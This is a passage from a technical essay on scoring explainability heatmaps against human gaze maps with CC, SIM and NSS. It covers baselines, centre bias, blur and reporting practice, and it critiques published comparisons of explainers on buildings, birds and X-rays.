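Two maps of the same size may not cover the same part of the picture. Many classifiers receive only a square cut from the middle of a photograph, so the explanation map covers that square, while the gaze map covers everything people saw. The researcher has to crop the gaze map in the same way before comparing the two, because stretching one to the size of the other would match the wrong places. Gaze prediction has a similar problem. *SMILER* (Wloka, Kunić and colleagues, 2018) describes a software library that runs 23 models of gaze through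 a common interface. Some of the models return a map of a fixed size and others trim the edges of the picture, so the library has to rescale some outputs and pad others.

Areas that are blank in both maps raise CC but leave SIM unchanged. Suppose we add four regions to the reversed map (0.22, 0.24, 0.27, 0.27), and that nobody looked at them and the explainer gives them zero. SIM is still 0.66, since the new regions add nothing to the overlap, but CC rises from -0.995 to 0.64. The new regions lower the average of both maps, so in both maps the original four are now above average or close to it, and the new ones are below. The order within the part that people looked at is as wrong as before. Black bars added to make a picture square have this effect, and it would be sensible to leave them out of the calculation. A large empty sky has the same effect, but there the agreement is real, though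 not very impressive.

#### Negative values

Some explainers return signed maps, in which positive values are evidence for the category and negative values are evidence against it. SIM is not meaningful with negative values, because they cannot be shares of a total. CC can be computed with them, but the result depends on how one handles them. For example, an explainer might return (0.4, 0.1, 0, -0.5) for the four regions.

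| Treatment | Resulting map | CC | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative values to zero | (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Take absolute values | (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.5) | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Subtract the minimum only | (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0) | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Subtracting the minimum without first removing the negative values gives the highest SIM of the three options, but it is the hardest to justify. It assigns zero importance to the strongest counter-evidence and gives the third region, which had no influence on the score, more than half as much importance as the first.

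Stefani and colleagues set negative values to zero, which affects only MambaLRP because none of their other explainers returns negative values. They argue that gaze is never negative, so a gaze map contains nothing to compare counter-evidence with, and they state that they are testing only the part of the explanation that supports the category. One could object that people do look at counter-evidence. In the bird experiment whose data they use, someone choosing between two similar species might well look at a mark that rules one of them out, and the gaze map would record this like any other fixation. If so, absolute values would be the fairer choice, at least for tasks in which people choose between alternatives. For signed maps, it seems best to compute scores with both zeroed and absolute values and see whether the conclusion changes.

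For maps with fine detail, the order of resampling and setting negative values to 0 also matters. If two neighbouring pixels have the values 1 and -1, shrinking the map averages them to 0. If the researcher sets the negative value to 0 first, the average is 0.5. Stefani and colleagues resample first.

#### The minimum

Bylinskii and colleagues list only division by the sum as preparation for SIM, whereas Stefani and colleagues subtract the minimum first. In the four-region example, subtracting the minimum from the gaze map and dividing by the sum gives (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0). The map with everything on the first region then gets a SIM of 0.67, with or without the added 0.5, and the reversed map falls from 0.66 to 0.17. The flat map becomes all zeros, so its SIM is undefined, as its CC already was.

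The subtraction removes most of the reward for a uniform background. The argument for it is that the zero point of many explanation maps is arbitrary. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture, gives each pixel the average score of the versions in which that pixel was visible, so even an irrelevant pixel gets a positive value. Without subtraction, this gives RISE an advantage on SIM over an explainer like Grad-CAM, whose maps usually contain zeros.

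The argument against subtracting the minimum is that every place in the picture may have had some importance, and that a single unusually low cell can determine how much is subtracted from all the others. For comparing explainers, the argument for subtracting seems stronger. Subtraction doesn't change a map whose minimum is already zero, so researchers can apply it to every map. They should report doing so, because otherwise nobody can compare the result with a SIM from another paper.

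SIM scores for the same gaze models on the same pictures, the Toronto dataset, differed across three publications compared by Wloka and colleagues. The model GBVS scored 0.50, 0.49 and 0.40, and AIM scored 0.43, 0.36 and 0.31. The first paper also gave scores with an added preference for the centre of the picture, and these were higher still. The rankings differed too, with the first paper placing the model eDN above CAS and the second placing CAS above eDN.

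Wloka and colleagues think the three groups probably ran the models in slightly different ways. They include output scaling and subsequent smoothing among the settings that users have to get right. Differences in how the groups built the gaze maps or programmed SIM could have had the same effect, and we can't distinguish these causes using the published numbers.

#### Changes that bend the scale

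Any operation that stretches some parts of the value range more than others changes both scores. Histogram matching, for example, keeps the cells' rank order but changes their values to fit a prescribed distribution. The MIT benchmark applied it to every submitted map until September 2014. According to Bylinskii and colleagues, it raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others by significant amounts, and the organizers decided to evaluate maps as submitted. Explanation software often brightens or sharpens maps for display, which affects the scores in a similar way.

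Saving a map as a JPEG can also distort its values, because the format stores only 256 levels of grey and its compression introduces errors that matter most where the values are low. Taking the explainer's numbers directly from memory or from an uncompressed file is safer than recovering them from a saved heatmap.

The researcher then computes CC and SIM for each picture and averages the scores. Stefani and colleagues also report the standard deviation over pictures, which helps reveal an explainer that does well on average but fails badly on some pictures.

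### Omissions and additions

SIM falls more when an explanation map leaves out something people looked at than when it adds something they ignored. The formula gives the same result when the two maps are swapped, but dividing each map by its sum creates this difference.

Start with a perfect copy of the gaze map and set part of it to zero, a part that had a share $m$ of the gaze. What remains sums to $1-m$, so the division by the sum makes every remaining value larger than the corresponding value in the gaze map. The smaller of the two is then always the gaze value, and these gaze values add up to

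$$\mathrm{SIM}_{\text{omission}} = 1-m$$

Now start again with a perfect copy and add a total of $a$ in places where nobody looked. The map sums to $1+a$, and the division shrinks every correct value to $Q_i/(1+a)$. This time the explanation map has the smaller values, so

$$\mathrm{SIM}_{\text{addition}} = \frac{1}{1+a}$$

Leaving out half of the gaze map reduces SIM to 0.50, while adding saliency equal to half of the map's total reduces it only to 0.67. An explainer would have to add as much as the entire gaze map contains to reduce SIM to 0.50 by additions alone. The loss is usually smaller if some of the added saliency falls where people looked.

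SIM treats omissions and additions symmetrically if we measure an addition as a share of the finished map. An addition of $a$ makes up a share $a/(1+a)$ of the total, and SIM falls by exactly that share. So an explainer loses 0.30 if it omits 30% of the gaze, and also 0.30 if 30% of its finished map lies where nobody looked and the rest is in the right proportions. The asymmetry appears when we measure the addition in raw values, as we do when we judge an extra blob on a heatmap by its brightness.

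An omission and an addition of the same size can lower CC by different amounts, depending on where the addition goes and how concentrated it is, even though Bylinskii and colleagues describe CC as treating omissions and additions equally. Removing the second region from a perfect copy of our gaze map gives (0.5, 0, 0.1, 0.1), and adding the same 0.3 to the last region gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4). SIM is 0.70 for the omission and 0.79 for the addition. CC is higher for the omission (0.75) than for the addition (0.66), because the addition creates a second peak where people hardly looked. If we spread the added 0.3 evenly over all four regions, CC remains at 1 and SIM is 0.93.

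Bylinskii and colleagues tested omissions on real gaze data. They took the gaze maps of the 300 photographs in their benchmark, set a random selection of each map's above-average pixels to zero, and compared the damaged map with the original.

| Share of above-average pixels deleted | CC | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

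The two columns make the difference in sensitivity look smaller than it is, because an uninformative map gets a CC of about 0 but a SIM well above 0. Bylinskii and colleagues therefore also express each drop as a percentage of the distance between a perfect score and a flat map's score, counting a flat map's CC as 0. On that scale, deleting a quarter of the pixels lowered CC by 15% and SIM by 33%, and deleting three quarters lowered them by 50% and 82%.

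Since omitting a share $m$ of the gaze gives a SIM of $1-m$, we can work out that the test deleted 22%, 41% and 55% of the gaze. These shares grow more slowly than the number of deleted pixels, which doubled and tripled and would have given 44% and 66% if the shares had kept pace. Perhaps the random draw could pick the same pixel more than once. The test only removed gaze, so it confirms that SIM is sensitive to omissions, but only the algebra supports the claim that additions lower the score less.

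SIM heavily penalizes an explainer that marks a single informative detail, because its map omits most of what people looked at. The map may omit the rest because the model used only that detail. CC penalizes such a map less if the detail is also where people looked most, as the map with everything on the first region shows.

### A check with NSS

Many papers report a third score alongside CC and SIM, the normalized scanpath saliency (NSS), which uses the fixations directly instead of the blurred gaze map. The researcher standardizes the explanation map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points people fixated. An NSS of 1 means that the map's values at those points were, on average, one standard deviation above the map's mean.

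CC and NSS are so closely related that each can serve as a check on the other. Suppose the fixations are random draws from the gaze density $Q$, which sums to 1. As Kümmerer and colleagues show, the expected NSS is then the average of the standardized map with the gaze density as weights, $\sum_i z^S_i Q_i$. The values $z^S_i$ sum to zero, so we can subtract the average of $Q$, which is $1/T$, from every weight without changing the result:

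$$\sum_i z^S_i Q_i = \sum_i z^S_i \Big(Q_i - \frac{1}{T}\Big) = T\,\sigma_Q \cdot \mathrm{CC}$$

Here $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of $Q$ over the $T$ cells. The factor $T\sigma_Q$ depends only on the gaze map and is positive unless that map is flat. It is large when people all looked at the same small area and small when their gaze was spread out. Since CC cannot exceed 1, $T\sigma_Q$ is the highest expected NSS that any explanation map can have for that picture. For the four regions it is 0.66, so the map with everything on the first region has an expected NSS of 0.66 × 0.87, or about 0.58.

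The deletion test of Bylinskii and colleagues shows how well this works with real fixations. As they deleted more pixels, NSS fell from 3.29 to 2.66, 2.18 and 1.57, while CC fell from 1.00 to 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50. The ratio of NSS to CC stayed close to constant, at 3.29, 3.13, 3.11 and 3.14.

CC and NSS should therefore normally have the same sign, and explainers that a paper tests on the same pictures should have roughly similar ratios of NSS to CC. Some published tables fail this check, but a table can fail without containing an error. CC uses the blurred gaze map and NSS the exact fixations, so the two can differ for an explanation map with very fine detail. The ratio also varies from picture to picture, so the average CC and average NSS can have opposite signs. If one picture has a CC of 0.3 and a ratio of 1, and another has a CC of -0.2 and a ratio of 3, the average CC is 0.05 and the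 average NSS is -0.15.

Both effects are most likely to reverse the sign when the scores are near zero. If a table has a CC of 0.4 and a clearly negative NSS, a mistake in the code is a more likely cause. The first things to check would be whether the fixations are in screen coordinates instead of image coordinates, and whether rows and columns are swapped.

### The calculation in pseudocode

The code below follows the pipeline of Stefani and colleagues, but makes subtracting the minimum optional and skips dividing by the range, which affects neither score. The last line of the calculation gives the expected NSS, to compare with the NSS from the actual fixations. Two tests catch most mistakes. Scoring a gaze map against itself must give a CC and a SIM of exactly 1. Scoring the map (1, 0, 0, 0) against (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), without subtracting the minimum, must give a CC of 0.87 and a SIM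 of 0.50.

```
function score(S, G, subtract_min):
    # S = explanation map, G = gaze density map,
    # both already cut to the same part of the picture

    S = resize_bilinear(S, shape of G)
    S = max(S, 0)                      # cell by cell
    G0 = G                             # unaltered gaze map, for the NSS

    if subtract_min:                   # affects SIM only
        S = S - min(S)
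        G = G - min(G)

    if sum(S) == 0 or sum(G) == 0:
        return "CC and SIM undefined"  # count these pictures

    P = S / sum(S)
    Q = G / sum(G)
    SIM = sum(min(P, Q))               # smaller value in each cell

    if sd(P) == 0 or sd(Q) == 0:
        return "CC undefined", SIM

    zP = (P - mean(P)) / sd(P)         # sd divides by the number of cells
    zQ = (Q - mean(Q)) / sd(Q)
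    CC = mean(zP * zQ)
    expected_NSS = sum(zP * G0) / sum(G0)

    return CC, SIM, expected_NSS
```

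## Judging whether a score is high or low

In their 2025 test on photographs of Mexican buildings, Ayyar and colleagues compared seven explainers with gaze maps. Average SIM ranged from 0.551 to 0.667, and average CC from 0.388 to 0.489. The scores rank the explainers but don't show whether any of them did well, because there is no score for a flat map, a blob in the middle of the picture or a second group of viewers. If a flat map had a SIM of 0.60 on those pictures, the explainer with the highest SIM would be only slightly better than a map that highlights nothing, and the one with the lowest would be worse.

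### Reference points from MIT300

Bylinskii and colleagues provide such reference points for their benchmark, MIT300.

| Map compared with the viewers' gaze | SIM | CC |
|---|---|---|
| Flat map | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Gaze map from another picture | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Blob in the middle | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| One viewer | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Limit of many viewers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The flat map's CC of 0.00 is a convention, since CC is undefined for a flat map. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (Borji, 2018) describes the same benchmark's chance map as having a random value in every pixel. The CC of that map is defined and close to zero. Its SIM can't be higher on average than a flat map's, so anyone who reports a chance score should say which map they used.

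For the second row, the researchers use the gaze map of another photograph, chosen at random. This map has the right blur and reflects people's general viewing habits, but contains no information about the picture in question. It gets a CC of 0.20 from those habits alone.

The center baseline is a Gaussian stretched to the shape of the picture. It scores slightly higher than a round one because interesting objects tend to be spread along the longer side. For the single-viewer baseline, Bylinskii and colleagues blur one person's fixations by one degree of visual angle, compare the result with a map of everyone else's fixations, and average the scores over all viewers.

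The last row is an extrapolation. Bylinskii and colleagues compared the maps of two groups of $n$ viewers, for every $n$ from 1 to 19, and fitted the curve $f(n) = an^b + c$ with a negative $b$, so that the score approaches $c$ as the groups grow. For both measures $c$ was 1.00, the highest value the fit allowed, but the 95% bounds are wide, at 0.76 to 1.24 for SIM and 0.82 to 1.18 for CC. There is still good theoretical reason to believe the 1.00, because the blurred maps of two very large groups from the same population should become identical, though no real study has groups that large.

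The blob scores higher than a single person on SIM but lower on CC. A person makes only four to six fixations in two seconds, so one person's map is blank over most of the picture, and SIM penalizes omissions heavily. The blob puts a little weight almost everywhere. Bylinskii and colleagues note that a wider blur might improve the single viewer's score. For now, an explainer with a SIM of 0.42 on MIT300 would match the group better than one person does, but worse than a blob that doesn't depend on the picture.

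The blob is a hard baseline to beat, even for models built to predict gaze. In Borji's table for MIT300, the older gaze model AIM scores below it on both SIM (0.40) and CC (0.31).

### Centre bias

Photographers usually put their subject near the middle, and viewers tend to look there whatever the picture shows. Bylinskii and colleagues report this centre bias in most eye-tracking datasets, across different kinds of pictures, videos and tasks. An explainer that always marks the middle will therefore match human gaze fairly well without using any information about the model. An explainer that marks the middle because the classifier used a bird there will also match fairly well, so CC and SIM can't distinguish between the two.

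An experiment by Kümmerer and colleagues suggests how much viewers' preference for the centre of an image can contribute to a score. They used gaze predictions from DeepGaze II, a neural network, for the 1,003 photographs in the MIT1003 dataset, each seen by 15 viewers. When they divided out the average centre preference and kept the rest of the processing the same, CC fell from 0.54 to 0.37 and SIM from 0.46 to 0.40.

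A simple central blob can score higher than gaze models. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, analysed webcam recordings of 2,993 US adults looking at 83 news images. Maps were scored by AUC, the probability that a map has a higher value at a place someone looked at than at a comparison place, so 0.5 is chance. With comparison places from anywhere in the frame, the blob scored 0.715, higher than all six gaze models tested. The best model, DeepGaze IIE, scored 0.692, and a map made from other viewers' gaze scored 0.735. With comparison places taken from people's gaze on other images, which removes the effect of people's shared tendency to look at the middle, the blob scored 0.502, DeepGaze IIE 0.534 and the other viewers' map 0.547. So even real people's gaze added little that was specific to the image, at least as a webcam records it.

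There is a simple check for explainers. Score each explanation map against the gaze maps of other pictures as well as its own. If the average CC is 0.40 with the right picture and 0.35 with the wrong ones, nearly all of the agreement comes from things the pictures have in common. A partial correlation is another option. If $r_{SG}$ is the CC between explanation and gaze, and $r_{SB}$ and $r_{GB}$ are their CCs with the blob, then

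$$r_{SG\cdot B} = \frac{r_{SG} - r_{SB}\,r_{GB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SB}^2)(1-r_{GB}^2)}}$$

is the correlation that remains after subtracting from both maps whatever the blob can predict. Take an explainer with a CC of 0.50 on a picture where gaze and blob correlate at 0.38. If its map correlates with the blob at 0.70, the partial correlation is 0.35. If it correlates at only 0.20, the partial correlation is 0.47.

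Such corrections also penalize maps that mark the middle for good reason. Bylinskii and colleagues note that under the AUC variant that takes its comparison points from other pictures, a correct prediction scores at chance when people looked at the centre. For explainers, this would affect pictures in which one large object fills the middle, which are the pictures classifiers handle best. It seems better to report the blob's score beside the map's uncorrected score than to report only a corrected score.

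Stefani and colleagues' results on bird photographs show why the blob's score is needed. Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network reached a CC of 0.74 both with human gaze and with the explanation maps of a vision transformer, a quite different network. People and both networks may pick up the same telling details. The scores may also be high because a bird usually sits near the middle against a plain background, so any map that roughly covers the bird will correlate with any other that does. Scores for the blob and the bird's outline would help decide between these possibilities, but Stefani and colleagues give neither.

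### Rescaling between chance and ceiling

With a floor and a ceiling, a raw score becomes a percentage of the distance between them:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{chance}}$$

The blob's SIM of 0.45 is 18% of the way from a flat map's score to perfect agreement: (0.45 - 0.33) / (1.00 - 0.33). On the same scale, the single viewer's map gets 7% and the other picture's gaze map about 1%. For CC the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, so rescaling leaves the same three maps at 38%, 53% and 20%. The rescaled percentages from SIM and CC are therefore no more interchangeable than the raw scores.

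The central blob can also serve as the floor. The score then measures how much better a map matches human gaze than the blob does. On that scale, the single viewer scores 24% for CC and -13% for SIM. With either floor, it is safer to average over pictures before rescaling, because the floor and ceiling for a single picture can be so close together that the ratio is meaningless.

#### Why baselines can't be borrowed

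A flat map's SIM depends on how much of the picture people looked at. If gaze covered a fraction $f$ of the picture evenly and the rest not at all, the flat map's SIM would be $f$. Longer viewing, a wider blur and additional viewers who look at different things all tend to increase that fraction. A SIM of 0.60 is 40% of the way from the flat map's score to the maximum of 1 if the flat map scores 0.33, but only 11% of the way if it scores 0.55.

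Even the two datasets of the MIT benchmark differ in these respects. According to Borji, 24 people viewed each CAT2000 picture for five seconds, compared with 39 people for two seconds on MIT300. CAT2000's 20 categories include cartoons and satellite images.

There is some indirect evidence that the floor is higher for the Mexican buildings than for MIT300. The ratio of NSS to CC falls as gaze spreads out. It is 3.29 at the human limit on MIT300, but in the results of Ayyar and colleagues it is about 2 for four of the seven explainers and lower for the other three. If those averages are reliable, people spread their gaze more widely over the buildings, so a flat map would probably score above 0.33 there. Calculating how far above would require the gaze maps.

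The blob's score doesn't carry over from one set of images to another either, and it is hard to guess. In Sirotkina's data, the blob got 91% of the way from chance to the score of other viewers on the news images, against 80% on MIT1003. It did relatively better on the news images even though gaze was less concentrated at the centre there. A circle around the centre with a radius of a quarter of the frame contained only 46% of the gaze on the news images, compared with 67% on MIT1003.

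### How high a score can go

The ceiling of 1.00 assumes a gaze map without sampling error. Real gaze maps come from a limited number of fixations, so even a perfect prediction of where people tend to look will not match them exactly. Kümmerer and colleagues measured this effect by drawing fixations from an invented gaze distribution and blurring them into gaze maps. They then scored the original distribution, with the same blur, against those maps. Its SIM was 0.25 with five fixations per map, 0.76 with 100, 0.83 with 200 and 0.92 with 1,000.

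MIT300 has roughly 200 fixations per picture (39 people with about five each). Its photographs differ from the invented distribution, so 0.83 is only a rough guide, but a realistic ceiling for SIM is probably well below 1.00. Using 0.83 as the ceiling raises the blob from 18% to 24%.

Another way to judge a score is to compare it with how well people agree with each other. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports rank correlations between models' maps and individual people's gaze maps as percentages of a human upper bound. This bound is the average correlation between one participant and another, which was 0.272 in one task and 0.248 in the other. Without it, a model's correlation of 0.2 would look poor, even though two people average less than 0.3.

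The correlation between two people's maps isn't really an upper bound on a model's score, though. Suppose each person's map is a common map plus independent individual differences. If two people's maps then correlate at 0.272, the common map correlates with each of them at $\sqrt{0.272}$, or about 0.52. A model that captured exactly what people have in common would score roughly 200% of the bound. A score of 100% means that the model predicts a person's map about as well as another person's map does, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

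Most explainability studies score maps against the gaze of a whole group, and for that a split-half ceiling is more suitable. Divide the viewers at random into two halves, make a gaze map from each, compute the CC between them, and repeat with many random splits. The average $r$ underestimates the ceiling, because each half has only half the viewers. Under the same assumption about individual differences, the Spearman-Brown formula from psychological testing corrects for this, and the highest CC that any map can expect against the full group is

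$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

If the two halves of the human data correlate at 0.70, the ceiling for Pearson correlation is 0.91. SIM has no formula for correcting the split-half score, so researchers have to report it uncorrected or extrapolate as Bylinskii and colleagues did.

The chest X-rays had only one reader, so they have no split-half ceiling, but the MIT300 scores suggest how low it might be. CC and SIM are both symmetric, so the CC of 0.53 and SIM of 0.38 for one viewer against the other 38 are also the scores of a 38-person map against one viewer. The radiologist may have made more fixations per image than the MIT300 viewers made in two seconds, which would raise the ceiling somewhat. Still, a CC of 0.35 on the X-rays could be much closer to the maximum than it looks.

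### Blur and the form of the map

Two maps can mark the same spot and still score below 1 because one is blurrier. Suppose the gaze map and the explanation map are round Gaussian blobs with the same centre, in a picture much larger than either blob. If one blob is $s$ times as wide as the other, CC is $2s/(1+s^2)$, and SIM can be calculated similarly.

| Width of the wider blob relative to the narrower | CC | SIM |
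|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

A difference in blur between the two maps lowers SIM, whichever map is blurrier. In a simulation by Bylinskii and colleagues, SIM reached its maximum only when both maps had the same blur, and it fell more steeply than the other measures when the blur differed.

Some explainers produce blurrier maps than others for reasons that have little to do with which regions they highlight. In the study by Stefani and colleagues, each cell of a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map covers 32 pixels of the enlarged picture, and bilinear interpolation smooths the map about as much as a Gaussian with a $\sigma$ of 13 pixels. Their explainer for the vision transformer uses a 28 by 28 grid, which reduces the equivalent $\sigma$ to 6.5 pixels. On the birds, the CC with gaze was 0.74 for Grad-CAM and 0.60 for the transformer's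 explainer. The gap could come from the networks, the explainers or the grids. One could test the effect of the grids by reducing the transformer's maps to 14 by 14 cells, enlarging them again and measuring how much of the gap remains.

The scale of the values also affects the score. Kümmerer and colleagues put the predictions of several gaze models into different forms and scored each form on MIT1003. In the equalized form, every pixel keeps its rank but the values are spread evenly from low to high. The density is the predicted probability of a fixation at each pixel, and the blurred density is the density with the same blur as the gaze maps. SalGAN is another neural network that predicts gaze.

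| Form of the prediction | DeepGaze II, SIM | DeepGaze II, CC | SalGAN, SIM | SalGAN, CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Density | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Blurred density | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

DeepGaze II made the same prediction in all three rows, and its SIM rose from 0.46 to 0.68 and its CC from 0.54 to 0.81 only because the researchers changed the form of that prediction. The form also changes the ranking. SalGAN is ahead when both models are scored on plain densities, and DeepGaze II is ahead when both are scored on blurred ones. The form even had a larger effect than the difference between the best and worst models. AIM was the weakest of the six they tested, but after they fitted its scale and centre preference to the dataset, its blurred density scored 0.55 on SIM and 0.61 on CC, which is better than DeepGaze II in equalized form.

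Comparisons of explainers have the same problem, because explainers output their values in different forms and usually nobody has adjusted for this. One explainer squares its values, while another takes their absolute size or cuts off everything below a threshold. Ayyar and colleagues' explainer, RFEM, builds on the older Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers. RFEM keeps only the unusually strong values in each part of the attention mechanism and sets them all to 1 before adding up the parts. It scored 0.661 on SIM and 0.450 on CC, against 0.647 and 0.410 for Attention Rollout. The thresholding may have removed places that people ignore, as its designers intended, or it may have moved the values onto a scale that suits the measures better.

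One remedy is to choose the best blur and rescaling of values for each explainer on a separate set of pictures, then compare the explainers on the rest. The MIT benchmark offers MIT1003 to builders of gaze models for this purpose. However, an adjusted map is no longer the explanation that a user would see, and blurring can spread importance onto places the model ignored. I would be wary of dropping either the adjusted or the unadjusted result, because comparing them helps explain why one explainer scores higher. Its lead probably reflects where its map places importance if it survives the adjustment, and how the map was blurred or scaled if it doesn't.

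### What to report

1. Report the flat map, the central blob and the gaze map of another picture, scored on the same pictures with the same code as the explainers. This takes a few extra lines and no new data.

2. Report a split-half human ceiling, with the number of viewers and whether it includes a correction for group size. If there was only one viewer, say that no ceiling is available.

3. State the blur of both maps. For the gaze map this means $\sigma$ in degrees and in pixels of the final grid. For the explanation map it means the size of the original grid, the method of enlarging it and any smoothing afterwards.

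4. Publish the score of every picture, and give the average with a confidence interval. Many papers print a standard deviation, which describes how much pictures differ and is easy to mistake for the uncertainty of the average. On the 107 test X-rays of Stefani and colleagues, Grad-CAM had a CC of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.28. The 95% interval for the average is about 0.10 to 0.21, so the agreement is weak but clearly above zero. An interval of this kind covers the choice of pictures only. Sirotkina resamples the viewers to get intervals, which is the right approach when the claim is about people in general, and a careful study would resample both.

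5. Compare explainers with a paired test, which uses the difference between their scores on each picture. Some pictures are easy for every explainer, and taking differences removes that shared variation. Ayyar and colleagues report a SIM of 0.667 for the class-specific version of RFEM and 0.661 for the plain one, with standard deviations of 0.080 and 0.055. If all 284 pictures entered the averages and the two sets of scores were unrelated, the difference would be about one standard error and could easily be chance. If the scores correlated at 0.8 across pictures, it would be about two standard errors. The published averages can't settle which is the case.

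6. Count the wrongly classified pictures and score them separately. When a network mistakes a sparrow for a finch, the map shows what counted towards "finch", and there is less reason to expect people to have looked there. Stefani and colleagues average over right and wrong answers alike. Their Vision Mamba misclassified about 39 of the 107 test X-rays and their best vision transformer about 20, so the averages for the two networks contain different proportions of mistakes. Comparing them on the X-rays that both classified correctly would remove this difference, though these are likely to be the easier cases.

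## What gaze comparisons of current explanation methods have found

Recent studies have compared model heatmaps with human gaze on buildings, birds, chest X-rays, faces and street scenes. Few of them also score a central blob on the same pictures as a baseline, so their results are more useful for ranking explanation methods than for judging whether any method matches gaze closely. Even the ranking changes with the pictures and the measure.

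### Seven explainers on one transformer

In their 2025 comparison, Ayyar and colleagues tested seven explainers on the same vision transformer, which they trained to classify the photographs of Mexican buildings. It reached 89.7% accuracy. Two of the explainers, Attention Rollout and RFEM, use only the transformer's attention weights, so they produce the same map for every category. The maps from the other five depend on the category. RFEM-Class and SAW multiply the attention weights by their gradients, which measure how sensitive the category's score is to each weight. Gradient × Relevance and AttnLRP trace the score back through the layers, and the last explainer is a version of Grad-CAM for transformers.

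The table lists the gaze scores beside the results of two faithfulness tests. The deletion test blanks out pixels from most to least important and averages the category's score as they are removed, so a lower result is better. The insertion test starts with an empty picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher result is better.

| Explainer | SIM | CC | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
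|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM-Class | 0.667 | 0.489 | 0.282 | 0.878 |
| RFEM | 0.661 | 0.450 | 0.323 | 0.867 |
| SAW | 0.655 | 0.458 | 0.296 | 0.861 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.647 | 0.410 | 0.345 | 0.848 |
| Gradient × Relevance | 0.625 | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.867 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.567 | 0.388 | 0.414 | 0.820 |
| AttnLRP | 0.551 | 0.417 | 0.315 | 0.552 |

AttnLRP's maps overlap least with human gaze, with the lowest SIM of the seven explainers, but its deletion score is third best. It is one of the two most faithful explainers on a stricter test, in which the researchers delete pixels once from the most important down and once from the least important up, then take the difference between the two results. On the buildings, AttnLRP scored 0.90, just behind RFEM-Class at 0.92 and well ahead of RFEM at 0.64. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, it came first.

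AttnLRP's low SIM is probably due in part to the checkerboard pattern in its maps. AttnLRP scores each patch of the picture separately, which leaves gaps in the map, and each gap lowers SIM if people looked there. On CC, AttnLRP is slightly ahead of Attention Rollout.

AttnLRP's insertion score is by far the worst, which seems to contradict the other two faithfulness tests. Its standard deviation across pictures is 0.445, compared with about 0.08 for every other explainer. A score between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.552 can't have a standard deviation above 0.50, so AttnLRP must have scored close to 0 on many pictures and close to 1 on many others. This looks more like the procedure failing on some pictures than a general weakness.

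CC and the deletion test rank the seven explainers in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.54 for SIM and deletion. Seven explainers are too few to conclude much from this. Each picture also shows a single building, so an explainer that marks the building will do fairly well on both gaze and deletion, even if it is wrong about which part of the building mattered.

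Ayyar and colleagues used a central blob as a baseline, but only in the double deletion test. It scored 0.13 on the buildings, and one of the seven explainers scored lower. They justify the baseline by arguing that images in standard classification datasets usually have one object near the centre, which is an equally good reason to score the blob against gaze.

### A high correlation with nothing at the peaks

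The same researchers ran the seven explainers on 1,000 pictures from SALICON, the mouse-tracking dataset of everyday scenes. CC and SIM were mostly higher than on the buildings, while the other two gaze measures, NSS and AUC, were lower. AttnLRP went from last place on SIM to a tie for first, at 0.716. As an outside check, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, by another researcher, reports Grad-CAM's SALICON scores for an ordinary convolutional network before the training on gaze that is the paper's main subject.

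| SALICON pictures | CC | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM-Class, transformer | 0.676 | 0.248 | 0.610 |
| AttnLRP, transformer | 0.673 | -0.053 | 0.494 |
| Grad-CAM, transformer | 0.630 | -0.035 | 0.498 |
| Grad-CAM, convolutional network (*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

AttnLRP's CC of 0.67 implies a close match with gaze, but its NSS and AUC are at chance (0 and 0.5). CC and NSS should normally have the same sign, and the two harmless causes of a mismatch can be ruled out. The mismatch can't come from comparing exact fixations with a blurred map, because Ayyar and colleagues had no separate fixations and treated the top 5% of pixels in the gaze map as fixated. It also can't come from a few pictures with a negative CC, because AttnLRP's CC has a standard deviation of only 0.109, so there can hardly have been any.

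The use of the top 5% changes the relation between the two measures, but it still sets a limit. Let $m$ be the average standardized value of the gaze map in its top 5%. An explanation map with an NSS of 0 is uncorrelated with a mask of those pixels, and the mask accounts for $m^2/19$ of the gaze map's variance, so

$$\mathrm{CC} \le \sqrt{1 - \frac{m^2}{19}}$$

The limit is 0.89 for $m = 2$, 0.73 for $m = 3$ and 0.60 for $m = 3.5$. A CC of 0.67 is therefore possible if gaze was not too concentrated, but the map would have to follow gaze very closely over the rest of the picture while being no better than average at the places people looked at most.

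Ayyar and colleagues attribute the low NSS and AUC to the number of objects in a SALICON picture, and take the high SIM and CC as evidence that the maps capture the overall distribution of attention. Several objects would spread people's gaze and lower NSS relative to CC, but it is hard to explain such a large drop this way. On the buildings, NSS was about twice CC for most explainers. On SALICON, it was about a third of CC for the five explainers with a positive NSS. Spread-out gaze alone would produce a ratio that low only if people looked evenly at nearly nine tenths of each picture. The convolutional network in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* also has a higher NSS than CC on SALICON pictures.

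A more likely cause is that the two pairs of measures used different gaze data, or that one pair used maps that were shifted, transposed or matched to the wrong pictures. This is an inference from the published numbers, and only the code could confirm it. It is also unclear from the numbers which pair is wrong. Until someone checks, AttnLRP's rise from last to joint first on SIM is weak evidence about AttnLRP.

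### Birds, faces and chest X-rays

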